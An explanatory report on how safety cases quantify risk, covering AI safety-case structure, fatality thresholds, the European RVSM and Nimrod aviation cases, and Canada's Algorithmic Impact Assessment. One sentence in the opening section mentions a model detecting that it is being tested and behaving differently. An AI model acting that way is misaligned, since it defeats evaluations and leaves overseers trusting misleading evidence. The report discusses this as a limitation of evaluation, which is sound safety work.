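# How safety cases quantify risk and inform decisions to deploy AI systems

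## What a safety case contains and how it expresses risk in numbers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways or oil rigs write safety cases to obtain a licence, and AI developers have begun to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. "Safe enough" can be defined by a numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size or a maximum expected number of deaths per year. Whoever decides on deployment then asks whether the evidence shows that the risk is below that limit.

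*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly assured safety by following design rules, and critics objected that a company could do this without examining the safety of its plant as a whole. There is still little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Some engineers have warned that a weak case, or a weak review of one, creates false assurance.

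### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch each part for an imaginary chatbot.

The scope covers the system version, its safeguards, its users and the period for which the conclusion holds. The imaginary chatbot is a network with one trillion parameters. Anyone with a free account can use it online, and a second AI flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for one year of improvements to prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the real system improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The scope is hard to define for frontier models because people use them for almost anything, and nobody can examine every scenario individually. If assurance becomes more difficult as models improve, developers may have to write cases for particular applications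 instead of general release.

A safety objective is the condition that a developer must show its system meets. It concerns outcomes, so running the best available tests does not count as one. Buhl and colleagues' objective for the chatbot is that its probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as requiring a driverless car to be at least as safe as a human driver. Regulators usually set the objective where the law requires a safety case. If the developer chooses it, the reviewer also has to judge that choice.

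The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The chatbot's developer argues that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries, then lists the dangerous capabilities and claims that the model has none of them to a worrying degree. This argument can fail because its logic is flawed, for instance if the list omits a capability, or because a test result does not support the claim based on it. Safety engineers look for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine a claim, because evidence about a complex system almost never proves a claim.

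Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to AI developers into four types:

- An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- A control argument holds that the system could not cause one given the measures in place around it.
- A trustworthiness argument grants that the system could do great harm and holds that it consistently behaves as its developers intend.
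- In a deference argument, the developer relies on credible AI advisers who judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. Buhl and colleagues thought that in 2024 only inability arguments had reasonably established methods. They also thought these arguments would eventually stop holding, because a model that keeps improving will at some point have the capabilities in question.

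The evidence supporting the claims can include test results, expert surveys, forecasts, mathematical models and records of company procedures. For the chatbot, it includes a report by outside testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour and a projection of how much users might improve the model after release. Test results are weaker evidence if a model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

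A safety case differs from a safety framework, which is a developer's general policy for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. A developer may base a safety case on its framework, for example by showing that a model stays below the framework's capability limits. The safety case must also explain why a model below those limits is safe enough, which a simple compliance check does not do.

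### Who has to prove what, and to whom

The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. A lack of known accidents is not enough to show this, and neither is a reviewer's failure to find a fault in a case too vague to test. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposed writing this burden of proof into AI regulation, with the regulator choosing the limits on risk. Its example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A regulator could not apply these figures as written because the proposal gives no period for them. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per year would permit a quite different amount of risk from one of 1 in 100,000 per model.

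Normally, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, uses the result. Inside a company, one team might write the case and another approve it before the leadership decides. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator has to accept the case before granting a licence, so the regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker.

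Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to check whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable, whether the smaller claims together show that the objective is met, and how strongly the evidence supports those claims. They also want reviewers to repeat some of the tests themselves. Clymer and colleagues would add a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as a court does. Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for third parties to judge whether a regulator reviewed one properly.

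The developer should keep checking a safety case after approval. If the case rests on the claim that a model refuses a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual share after release, and update the case if someone finds a new way around the refusals.

### Probability limits and expected deaths

Expected fatalities are the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes for a stated period:

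expected fatalities per year = p₁ × n₁ + p₂ × n₂ + …

An outcome that kills n people and has a yearly probability p contributes p × n expected deaths a year. For example, an outcome that kills 1,000 people and has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ contributes 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 0.0001 expected deaths a year, or one death per 10,000 years on average.

The chatbot's objective, however, covers events that kill *at least* 1,000 people, with no maximum. Suppose the only possible disaster would kill 10 million. At the same probability, the expected toll is 10⁻⁷ × 10,000,000 = 1 death a year. The two systems are in the same position relative to the probability limit, but their expected deaths differ by a factor of 10,000. A cap on expected deaths would distinguish them, as would a series of probability limits that tighten as the death toll rises. Clymer and colleagues recommend the series of limits, following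 the risk tables used in civil aviation.

An acceptable probability of catastrophe must also state the period it covers. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% per "deployment window" as an example, with catastrophe meaning something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If the window lasts a year, that limit is 10,000 times looser than 10⁻⁷ per year. Even if a catastrophe killed only 1,000 people, it would allow one expected death a year. Both figures are illustrations, but they show how much two careful groups writing about the same technology in the same year could differ when choosing an example figure.

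The expected number of deaths also doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare catastrophes. Suppose one system kills one person every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people. Both have an expectation of one death a year. After thirty years the first has killed thirty people, while the second has most likely killed nobody. The chance that it has killed nobody is 0.999³⁰, or about 97%. The second system would therefore probably have the better record despite having the same expected deaths, but many people would object to it because it could kill 1,000 people at once.

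No developer can observe a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that data on past AI incidents are scarce, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement. Experts will disagree, and the highest estimates dominate the average. If a reviewer gives equal weight to estimates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times a limit of 10⁻⁷, even though one of the two experts put the risk a hundred times below that limit. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests splitting a scenario into steps and having different people estimate each step, so that no one person controls the total.

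### Frequency–severity curves

Engineers use an F-N curve to show how often accidents of different sizes happen, which the average doesn't show. For every number of deaths N, the curve gives the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. For the system that kills one person every year, the curve's height is 1 at N = 1 and zero from N = 2 onward. For the other system, the height is 0.001 from N = 1 to N = 1,000 and zero beyond that. Adding up the heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the area under the curve, which equals the expected deaths per year and is 1 for both systems.

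A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets one point on that limit. It classes an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE's later document for inspectors of chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extends the point to other death tolls with a line of slope −1 on logarithmic axes. F multiplied by N is constant along this line, at 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01, so the line allows 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years and 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. Adding the values of F on the line for every N from 1 to 1,000 gives about 0.075 expected deaths a year. The guidance gives a figure of 75,000 for the same boundary, which fits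 if the unit is deaths per million years.

Regulators and their advisers have disagreed about whether one accident with 1,000 deaths should count for more than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought it should, and in 1980 proposed a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. The coefficient is applied as an exponent to the number of deaths, so a single accident with 1,000 deaths counts as about 4,000. In its guidance for chemical sites, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to prefer unweighted expected deaths because research had questioned explicit weighting of this kind. The choice is an ethical one that accident data can't settle.

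The vertical axis can measure money as well as lives. Around 1980 the reactor company General Atomic proposed a limit line for property damage. The line passed through $300 million, roughly the most that insurers would then cover, at a frequency of about 10⁻⁵ a year, which is an expected loss of about $3,000 a year. Its slope was −1, so damage of $30 million could occur ten times as often.

### Where the limits come from

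HSE sorts risks into three regions. In all but exceptional cases, it rules out risks in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life. People tolerate the risks in between to gain some benefit, provided the operator keeps the residual risk, which remains after safeguards are in place, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

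Under this rule an operator must adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's guidance for chemical sites valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested ceiling of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. A measure that prevents 0.1 expected deaths over the life of a plant is worth £165,000 at that value. The operator might have to spend up to ten times that amount if the risk is near the top of the tolerable region, but could decline a measure costing only modestly more than £165,000 if the risk is near the bottom. A plant that meets every numerical limit can therefore still fail this rule if its operator left out a cheap improvement.

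| Regulator | What the figure limits | Level per year |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | Risk of death for a worker, upper limit of tolerable | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE | Risk of death for a member of the public, upper limit of tolerable | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE | Risk of death for either, upper limit of broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| NRC | Average risk of early death within 1 mile of a reactor site | 5 in 10,000,000 |
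| NRC | Average risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| NRC | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 |
| NRC | Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 |

HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". British construction workers died at a rate of 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000, far below the limit for workers. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable by the table, but HSE still pursued the matter because some landlords were endangering tenants to avoid paying for safety checks. The figure for 50 deaths comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and an AI model used worldwide has even less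 in common with a chemical plant near housing.

The American figures are instead based on the risks people already bear. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC set out to define how safe a reactor should be. In 1986 it decided that the risk of early death from a reactor should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents, and that the risk of fatal cancer from a reactor should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The 0.1% is a share of a background risk, not the probability of a fatal accident. An industry method that the NRC endorsed in 2020 converts these shares into the two individual risks in the table, which imply a background of 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people a year and 2 cancer deaths per 1,000.

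The health effects of an accident are hard to calculate, so the NRC mostly works with events at the plant instead, namely core damage and early release. Limits on these events can fail to match the health goals they stand for. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the agency's staff spent years trying to define a "large release" to go with a guideline of one in a million per year. They found that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and they gave up in 1993. The 1986 policy is still in force. It contains no goal for property damage, and the NRC does not accept the safety goals as the sole basis for a licensing decision.

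Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, ties its decisions to HSE's 2001 framework. In the United States, applicants under a new licensing route called Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. This lets companies make some of the choices about objectives that the regulator used to make. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to delete "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of the British rule, from the radiation rules while keeping the exposure limits.

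### Borrowing a limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators reviewed the limits used in other industries and copied them. Many ended up with the same limit on individual risk, one in a million per year. Limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths vary widely, from a yearly probability of 10⁻⁶ for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The 10⁻⁷ in the chatbot example falls within that range, but this lends it little support because the range spans a factor of 100,000.

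Copying the individual limit would be worse. It caps the risk to each person regardless of how many people are exposed, so expected deaths grow with the exposed population. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one-in-a-million risk of death a year, that is 0.01 expected deaths a year. Frontier models are sold around the world, and the same risk to each of eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

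The figure also depends on how broad the risk category is. American regulators used to apply a limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ to each of three hazards of a rocket launch, for a total of 90 × 10⁻⁶, and later replaced these with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all three. An AI company that sets separate limits for biological, cyber and other risks has to make each one stricter than a single limit on all of them.

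For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company would state how much risk is too much, work out which model capabilities would push the risk past that level, and then test for those capabilities, which is easier than estimating deaths. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that capability thresholds were still the industry's usual criterion. These thresholds are not expressed in units of harm, and neither are risk scores added up from a questionnaire, such as the one in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

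Many developers also measure uplift, the increase in risk that a system causes over the risk without it. This is sensible for harms that occur anyway, such as cyberattacks, as long as the increase is measured in absolute terms, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths when the cause is common, like heart disease, than when it is rare, like shark bites. But developers choose different baselines, and some baselines already include the AI models on the market. If each new model may add 10⁻⁷ to the yearly probability of a disaster just before its release, ten models can together add 10⁻⁶ even though each safety case correctly shows that its limit was met.

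## Two aviation safety cases: European airspace in 2002 and the Nimrod aircraft

In January 2002, 41 states in and around Europe halved the minimum vertical distance between aircraft at high altitude. They relied on a safety case that put the risk of a fatal collision at about a fifth of the permitted level. Between 2001 and 2005, a contractor and the British Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, and the ministry accepted it although much of the hazard analysis was unfinished. One of the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

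### The collision target

The European change introduced the Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM), which cut the required vertical distance between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. This made room for six more flight levels. Sultana (2012), in *Ten years of RVSM*, put the gain in capacity at up to 25% and the benefit to aircraft operators at about €3.9 billion a year. Sultana had managed the programme at Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic control, and so had an interest in its success.

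Eurocontrol took its safety objective, known in aviation as a target level of safety, from International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) guidance. Collisions caused by a loss of vertical separation may produce at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. Errors in altimeters and autopilots may account for no more than half of that rate.

At 10 million flight hours a year, the target allows 10⁷ × 5 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.05 fatal accidents a year, or one in 20 years. A mid-air collision counts as two accidents, one for each aircraft, so this is about one collision in 40 years. Because the target is set per flight hour, doubling traffic doubles the number of accidents allowed. If each accident killed 100 people, 0.05 accidents a year would mean five expected deaths a year.

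### How Eurocontrol estimated the risk

Collisions are too rare to count, so Eurocontrol multiplied two quantities that it could estimate:

collision risk = frequency of horizontal overlap × probability of vertical overlap

Horizontal overlap occurs when one aircraft passes directly above another on the next level. This is rare, so analysts counted all passes within half a nautical mile and scaled the result down to the size of an average aircraft, about 130 feet. *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004) reports 4,321 such passes in about 63,000 flight hours, based on data from three ground stations. Aircraft flying in the same direction passed directly overhead 4.3 times as often as an even spread would imply, so Eurocontrol corrected the estimate, which simple scaling would have made too low.

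Vertical overlap means that two aircraft supposedly 1,000 feet apart are at the same height. A faulty altimeter can cause this without anyone noticing, since the pilot and the controller both rely on its reading. The ground stations measured height independently of the altimeter. Aviation Today (2002) described each station as a central site surrounded by four receivers, which worked out an aircraft's position from its radar transponder signals. The altimeter's error was the difference between the measured height and the reported height, after a correction for the weather.

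Analysts then fitted an error curve to each aircraft type and weighted it by the type's share of flights. The errors typically had a standard deviation of around 50 feet, but a collision requires errors that add up to nearly 1,000 feet. The result therefore depends on the far tails of the curves, where there are hardly any measurements.

In the second edition of the safety case, dated August 2001, Eurocontrol multiplied 9.01 × 10⁻³ by 2.22 × 10⁻⁸ to get about 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour. It then added 0.82 × 10⁻⁹ for operational errors, such as a pilot climbing to the wrong level or a controller giving the wrong clearance. These errors made up four-fifths of the estimated risk, and the ground stations could barely measure them.

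| Estimate (10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour) | Instrument errors | Operational errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before the change | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.02 |
| Safety case after the change | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2003 monitoring report | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 2004 monitoring report | 0.03 | 0.78–1.94 | 0.81–1.97 |
| Maximum under the target | 2.5 | no separate limit | 5 |

### The go decision

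Eurocontrol's Provisional Council, which represents the member states, had to decide in July 2001 whether to go ahead the following January. EUROCONTROL's *European Programme for Implementation of Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum (RVSM)* (2001) named the readiness of aircraft operators, the readiness of the states and the safety case as the three main elements of the decision. The estimated risk was therefore necessary for approval but was not enough on its own. Without approval in July, the programme would be delayed.

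The year before, Kelly reported in Flight International that Eurocontrol considered missing the safety case's deadline one of the programme's three major risks. Sultana recalled that the team knew its safety targets but had "no experience to learn from". The team planned to send the safety case to Eurocontrol's Safety Regulation Commission in May and to the council and an ICAO planning group in July. Sultana also said that colleagues in Eurocontrol's own safety regulation unit had helped draw up the case, so its reviewers and authors were not fully separate.

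Just before the meeting, Learmount reported that four participating countries had not met all the technical and operational conditions. The council approved the change on 12 July anyway. According to Flight International, a committee still had to analyse the monitoring results and confirm that aircraft met the requirements. The second edition of the safety case appeared a month after the vote. The council had therefore approved the change before the evidence was complete, on condition that the remaining checks succeeded.

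### What the calculation left out

Most aircraft in this airspace carry a collision-avoidance system, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. Eurocontrol left the system's benefits out of the calculation. It reasoned that the system can only reduce risk, so the true risk must be lower than the estimate.

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin disputed this step. In Ladkin's *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03* (2002), the objection is that the system can increase risk in some situations. Over Switzerland in September 2000, for instance, avoidance manoeuvres had set off a chain reaction among several aircraft. Ladkin's other examples included the collision of a Tupolev airliner with a DHL cargo plane over southern Germany in July 2002, less than six months after the change. To justify Eurocontrol's conclusion, an analyst would have to divide encounters into types and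 add up their risks:

overall risk = R₁ × P₁ + R₂ × P₂ + …

Here R is the risk in one type of encounter with the system switched on, and P is the share of encounters of that type. Suppose all encounters were equally risky without the system, and that it cut the risk by 90% in 99% of them but multiplied it by 100 in the other 1%. The overall risk would then rise by about 10%.

Eurocontrol staff told Ladkin in November 2002 that an earlier project had done this calculation. In *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case*, Ladkin reported finding only a simulation based on a couple of days of radar data, which did not include the calculation. This is one side's account of the dispute. Ladkin claimed only that the safety case had failed to show that the airspace met its target, not that the airspace missed it. One collision could not settle whether the airspace met the target, because a collision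 could happen in the first year even if the average were one in several decades.

The safety case also includes at least one judgement that the total does not show. It rated the risk from false alerts by an older version of the collision-avoidance software "not tolerable", but accepted it for the time being, partly because only about 3% of flights used that version.

### Monitoring after the change

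By 2004 the estimate of instrument risk had fallen to almost a hundredth of its limit because of two full years of measurements and work on aircraft that failed the requirements. The estimate of operational risk was rising and was based on much weaker data. In four months, participating states sent in 51 reports of altitude errors, and 29 were usable. Nine of these described deviations of 1,000 feet or more, enough to put an aircraft on the next level, though no other aircraft was involved.

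The range in the table for 2004 comes largely from uncertainty about regions that reported no errors. If those regions had none, the lower figure is closer to the truth, but staff there may have left errors unreported. Izquierdo calculated that if only one error in five was being reported, the upper estimate would already exceed the target and the lower one would reach it around 2010. The report still called operations "tolerably safe", but warned that nobody could say with high confidence that the real risk was below the target.

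The reporting problem persisted, and it was Eurocontrol's main worry in its first public report on air traffic safety, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states*. SKYbrary's *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace* (2022) reproduces a February 2008 alert warning controllers and crews that operational errors had kept increasing and had raised the estimated collision risk. Some aircraft operators had filed flight plans that listed unapproved aircraft as approved for the airspace.

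Accident counts are a poor check on such a low risk. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists one fatal accident on scheduled flights in the region that year, a crash into terrain. With 10 million flight hours a year, the chance of a year without a collision is about 97.5% if the risk is on target and about 78% if it is ten times the target. Ladkin estimated in 2002 that a statistical check would take 10 to 20 years of data. That much time has passed, but traffic and equipment have changed.

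Other regions use the same target, but not all meet it. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* puts the total risk for 2023 at 1.51 × 10⁻⁹, below the target, with nearly all of it from operational errors. A paper for an ICAO meeting put the 2023 risk in an airspace monitored by a US agency above the target, after 63 occurrences in which aircraft spent a combined 48 minutes at the wrong level. Researchers have also studied halving the separation again, to 500 feet. In *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues (2025) found that the risk from instrument errors could in theory stay within the target by a small margin. They listed the collision-avoidance system among the problems to solve first.

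### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230 was lost after a fire on 2 September 2006. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, cleared the flight crew and published its report in October 2009. Haddon-Cave traced the fire to fuel that had most probably reached a hot-air duct. The same kind of duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* says that incident should have been a "wake up call".

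The Nimrod safety case cost £400,000 and came some thirty years after the aircraft entered service. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it with the Ministry of Defence project team that managed the aircraft, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers.

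BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had assigned them a risk level. No one can add up an aircraft's total risk when so many of its hazards have no estimate. Readers can also easily mistake a blank entry for zero risk.

The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a fleet that had a fatal fire once in 50 years on average would still have about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one.

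The checks on the Nimrod safety case failed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had not told the Ministry of Defence how much work remained when it presented the case as finished. The ministry's team signed it off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ supported the decision without checking that BAE Systems had dealt with all the hazards. The ministry's team was also poorly placed to judge the case because it had helped to produce it.

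Haddon-Cave recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness, which the ministry set up in 2010. He also wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists six principles for Risk Cases, including that they should be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", so that the people running a system do more of the thinking themselves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the ministry considered Risk Cases and rejected them. The paper also objects to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that reviewers of AI systems read a risk case alongside the safety case, partly because Haddon-Cave meant Risk Cases to replace safety cases.

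### Confirmation bias and independent review

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used failures of this kind to make a broader objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount signs that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wanted safety engineers to set out instead to find ways the system could cause harm.

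Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can do this, and that a written argument gives them claims to dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe the document as "an instrument for wider challenge" as well as a basis for decisions. The airspace case partly supports them. Eurocontrol had written down its assumption about collision avoidance, so Ladkin could challenge it from outside the organisation. But his critique came after the change had taken effect, when reversing it would have meant reorganising the airspace of 41 states. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but this did not help because QinetiQ did not do the checking before the ministry accepted the case. Independent review can therefore correct the bias only if the reviewers examine the evidence themselves and can still delay the decision.

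Feakins and colleagues argue that developers should gather evidence throughout a system's design and use, and they criticise AI safety cases that mostly test a finished model. By comparison, they say, aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made during development, and tests are only part of the argument. The Nimrod case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, so it could only cover the existing design, and removing a hazard would have meant modifying aircraft already in service.

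### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on this question, and the two aviation cases show why it is difficult to study. All the European states changed their airspace on the same night, so there was no comparable group that made the change without a safety case. They also introduced new equipment, procedures and monitoring, any of which could have affected safety. Izquierdo found that altitude errors were about as frequent after the change as before in the states that supplied usable reports. This is mild evidence that the change did no harm, but we can't tell from it whether the safety case helped. The Nimrod is an example of a safety case failing badly, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

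Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident involving a modern civil aircraft that was caused by a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to mistakes in the requirements themselves, which can begin with an overlooked hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor would trigger the flight-control software. This record is only indirect evidence about the effect of writing a safety case, because it reflects the whole process of designing, testing and certifying aircraft.

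## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment: a risk score from a questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they use software to make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or who may enter the country. The answers are worth points, and the total determines which of four impact levels the system falls into. Departments have more duties at higher levels, including outside review and having a human make the final decision. Unlike the analysts who wrote the airspace safety case, the department does not have to estimate how often the system will cause harm.

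The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the assessment. It took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, and the Secretariat is its staff. The Directive applies to simple rule-based programs as well as neural networks, but not to systems still in testing. Departments must complete a new assessment after a significant change to a system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

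### How the points add up

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Area | What the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, groups of clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, developer, accountability | 9 | 17 |
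| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs and keeps learning in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | Type of administrative decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted, and when | 4 | 10 |
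| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | | **41** | **77** |

The raw score is the number of risk points as a percentage of 169. The department deducts 15% of the raw score if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, and nothing otherwise.

Take an invented system that decides who qualifies for a disability benefit. The department's answers earn 98 risk points and 62 mitigation points. Since 62 is 80.5% of 77, the deduction applies:

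raw score = 98 ÷ 169 = 58%

final score = 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%

Level III runs from 51% to 75% and Level II from 26% to 50%, so the deduction moves the system down a level. With 61 mitigation points, the department would have scored 79.2% and received no deduction, and the system would have stayed at Level III. One mitigation point can therefore change the level, although a Level III system drops to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59%. The deduction doesn't depend on which measures earned the points. A department that consulted nobody would lose 10 points but could still score 67 out of 77, or 87%, and receive the deduction.

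Officials set the points for each question, such as whether the system uses personal data, by judging its importance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. As a result, a system with the worst possible answers in the impact area and no points anywhere else would score 52 ÷ 169, or 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". Such a system is unlikely to exist, because one with grave effects would normally get points for its data and clients too. Adding points still differs from calculating expected harm, which rises tenfold if severity rises tenfold and the probability stays the same. In the AIA, the whole impact area can contribute no more than 31 percentage points, slightly less than the data area.

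### What each level requires

The government last amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The changes increased the accountability of senior officials and strengthened testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Secretariat also added more detailed questions to the AIA about systems, algorithms and impacts.

The numbers of reviewers below come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other duties come from the 2023 text of the Directive.

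| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision about a client | Approval to operate (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Software may decide | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

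The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the 2025 amendments, kept the existing approvals for Levels III and IV. It proposed that an assistant deputy minister, the senior official in charge of a program, approve systems at Levels I and II, and that people take part in quality assurance at those levels and be able to override the software.

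Other duties grow with the level. Under the 2023 rules, from Level II upwards, staff need documentation on the system and the department must analyse how the system affects different groups of people. Staff also need training courses from Level III and recurring courses at Level IV. Some duties apply to every system, such as consulting lawyers, testing for bias and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

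The 15% deduction moves the disability benefit system from Level III to Level II, where the software can refuse an applicant by itself. At Level III, an official would have to make every final decision and the deputy head would have to approve the system. The department can therefore drop one of the strongest safeguards, human judgement in each case, because it has enough others. This may be reasonable if the others work well, but the department doesn't have to show that they reduce errors as much as a human decision-maker would.

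### Compliance and the quality of the answers

A department completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it checks that the answers match the system it built. It then posts the results on the Open Government Portal, the Government of Canada's public data website. Posted assessments include one from Veterans Affairs Canada for a mental health benefit and one for the proof-of-vaccination feature of ArriveCAN, the border app from the Covid-19 pandemic.

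*The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, counted only 18 published assessments about five years after the Directive took effect. That is a small number for a whole government, but calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing which systems needed an assessment. In 2025, the government published an early version of a register of its AI systems. Officials compiled it partly from access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, which suggests that the published assessments alone were an incomplete record of the government's AI systems. Some systems in the register may fall outside the Directive, though.

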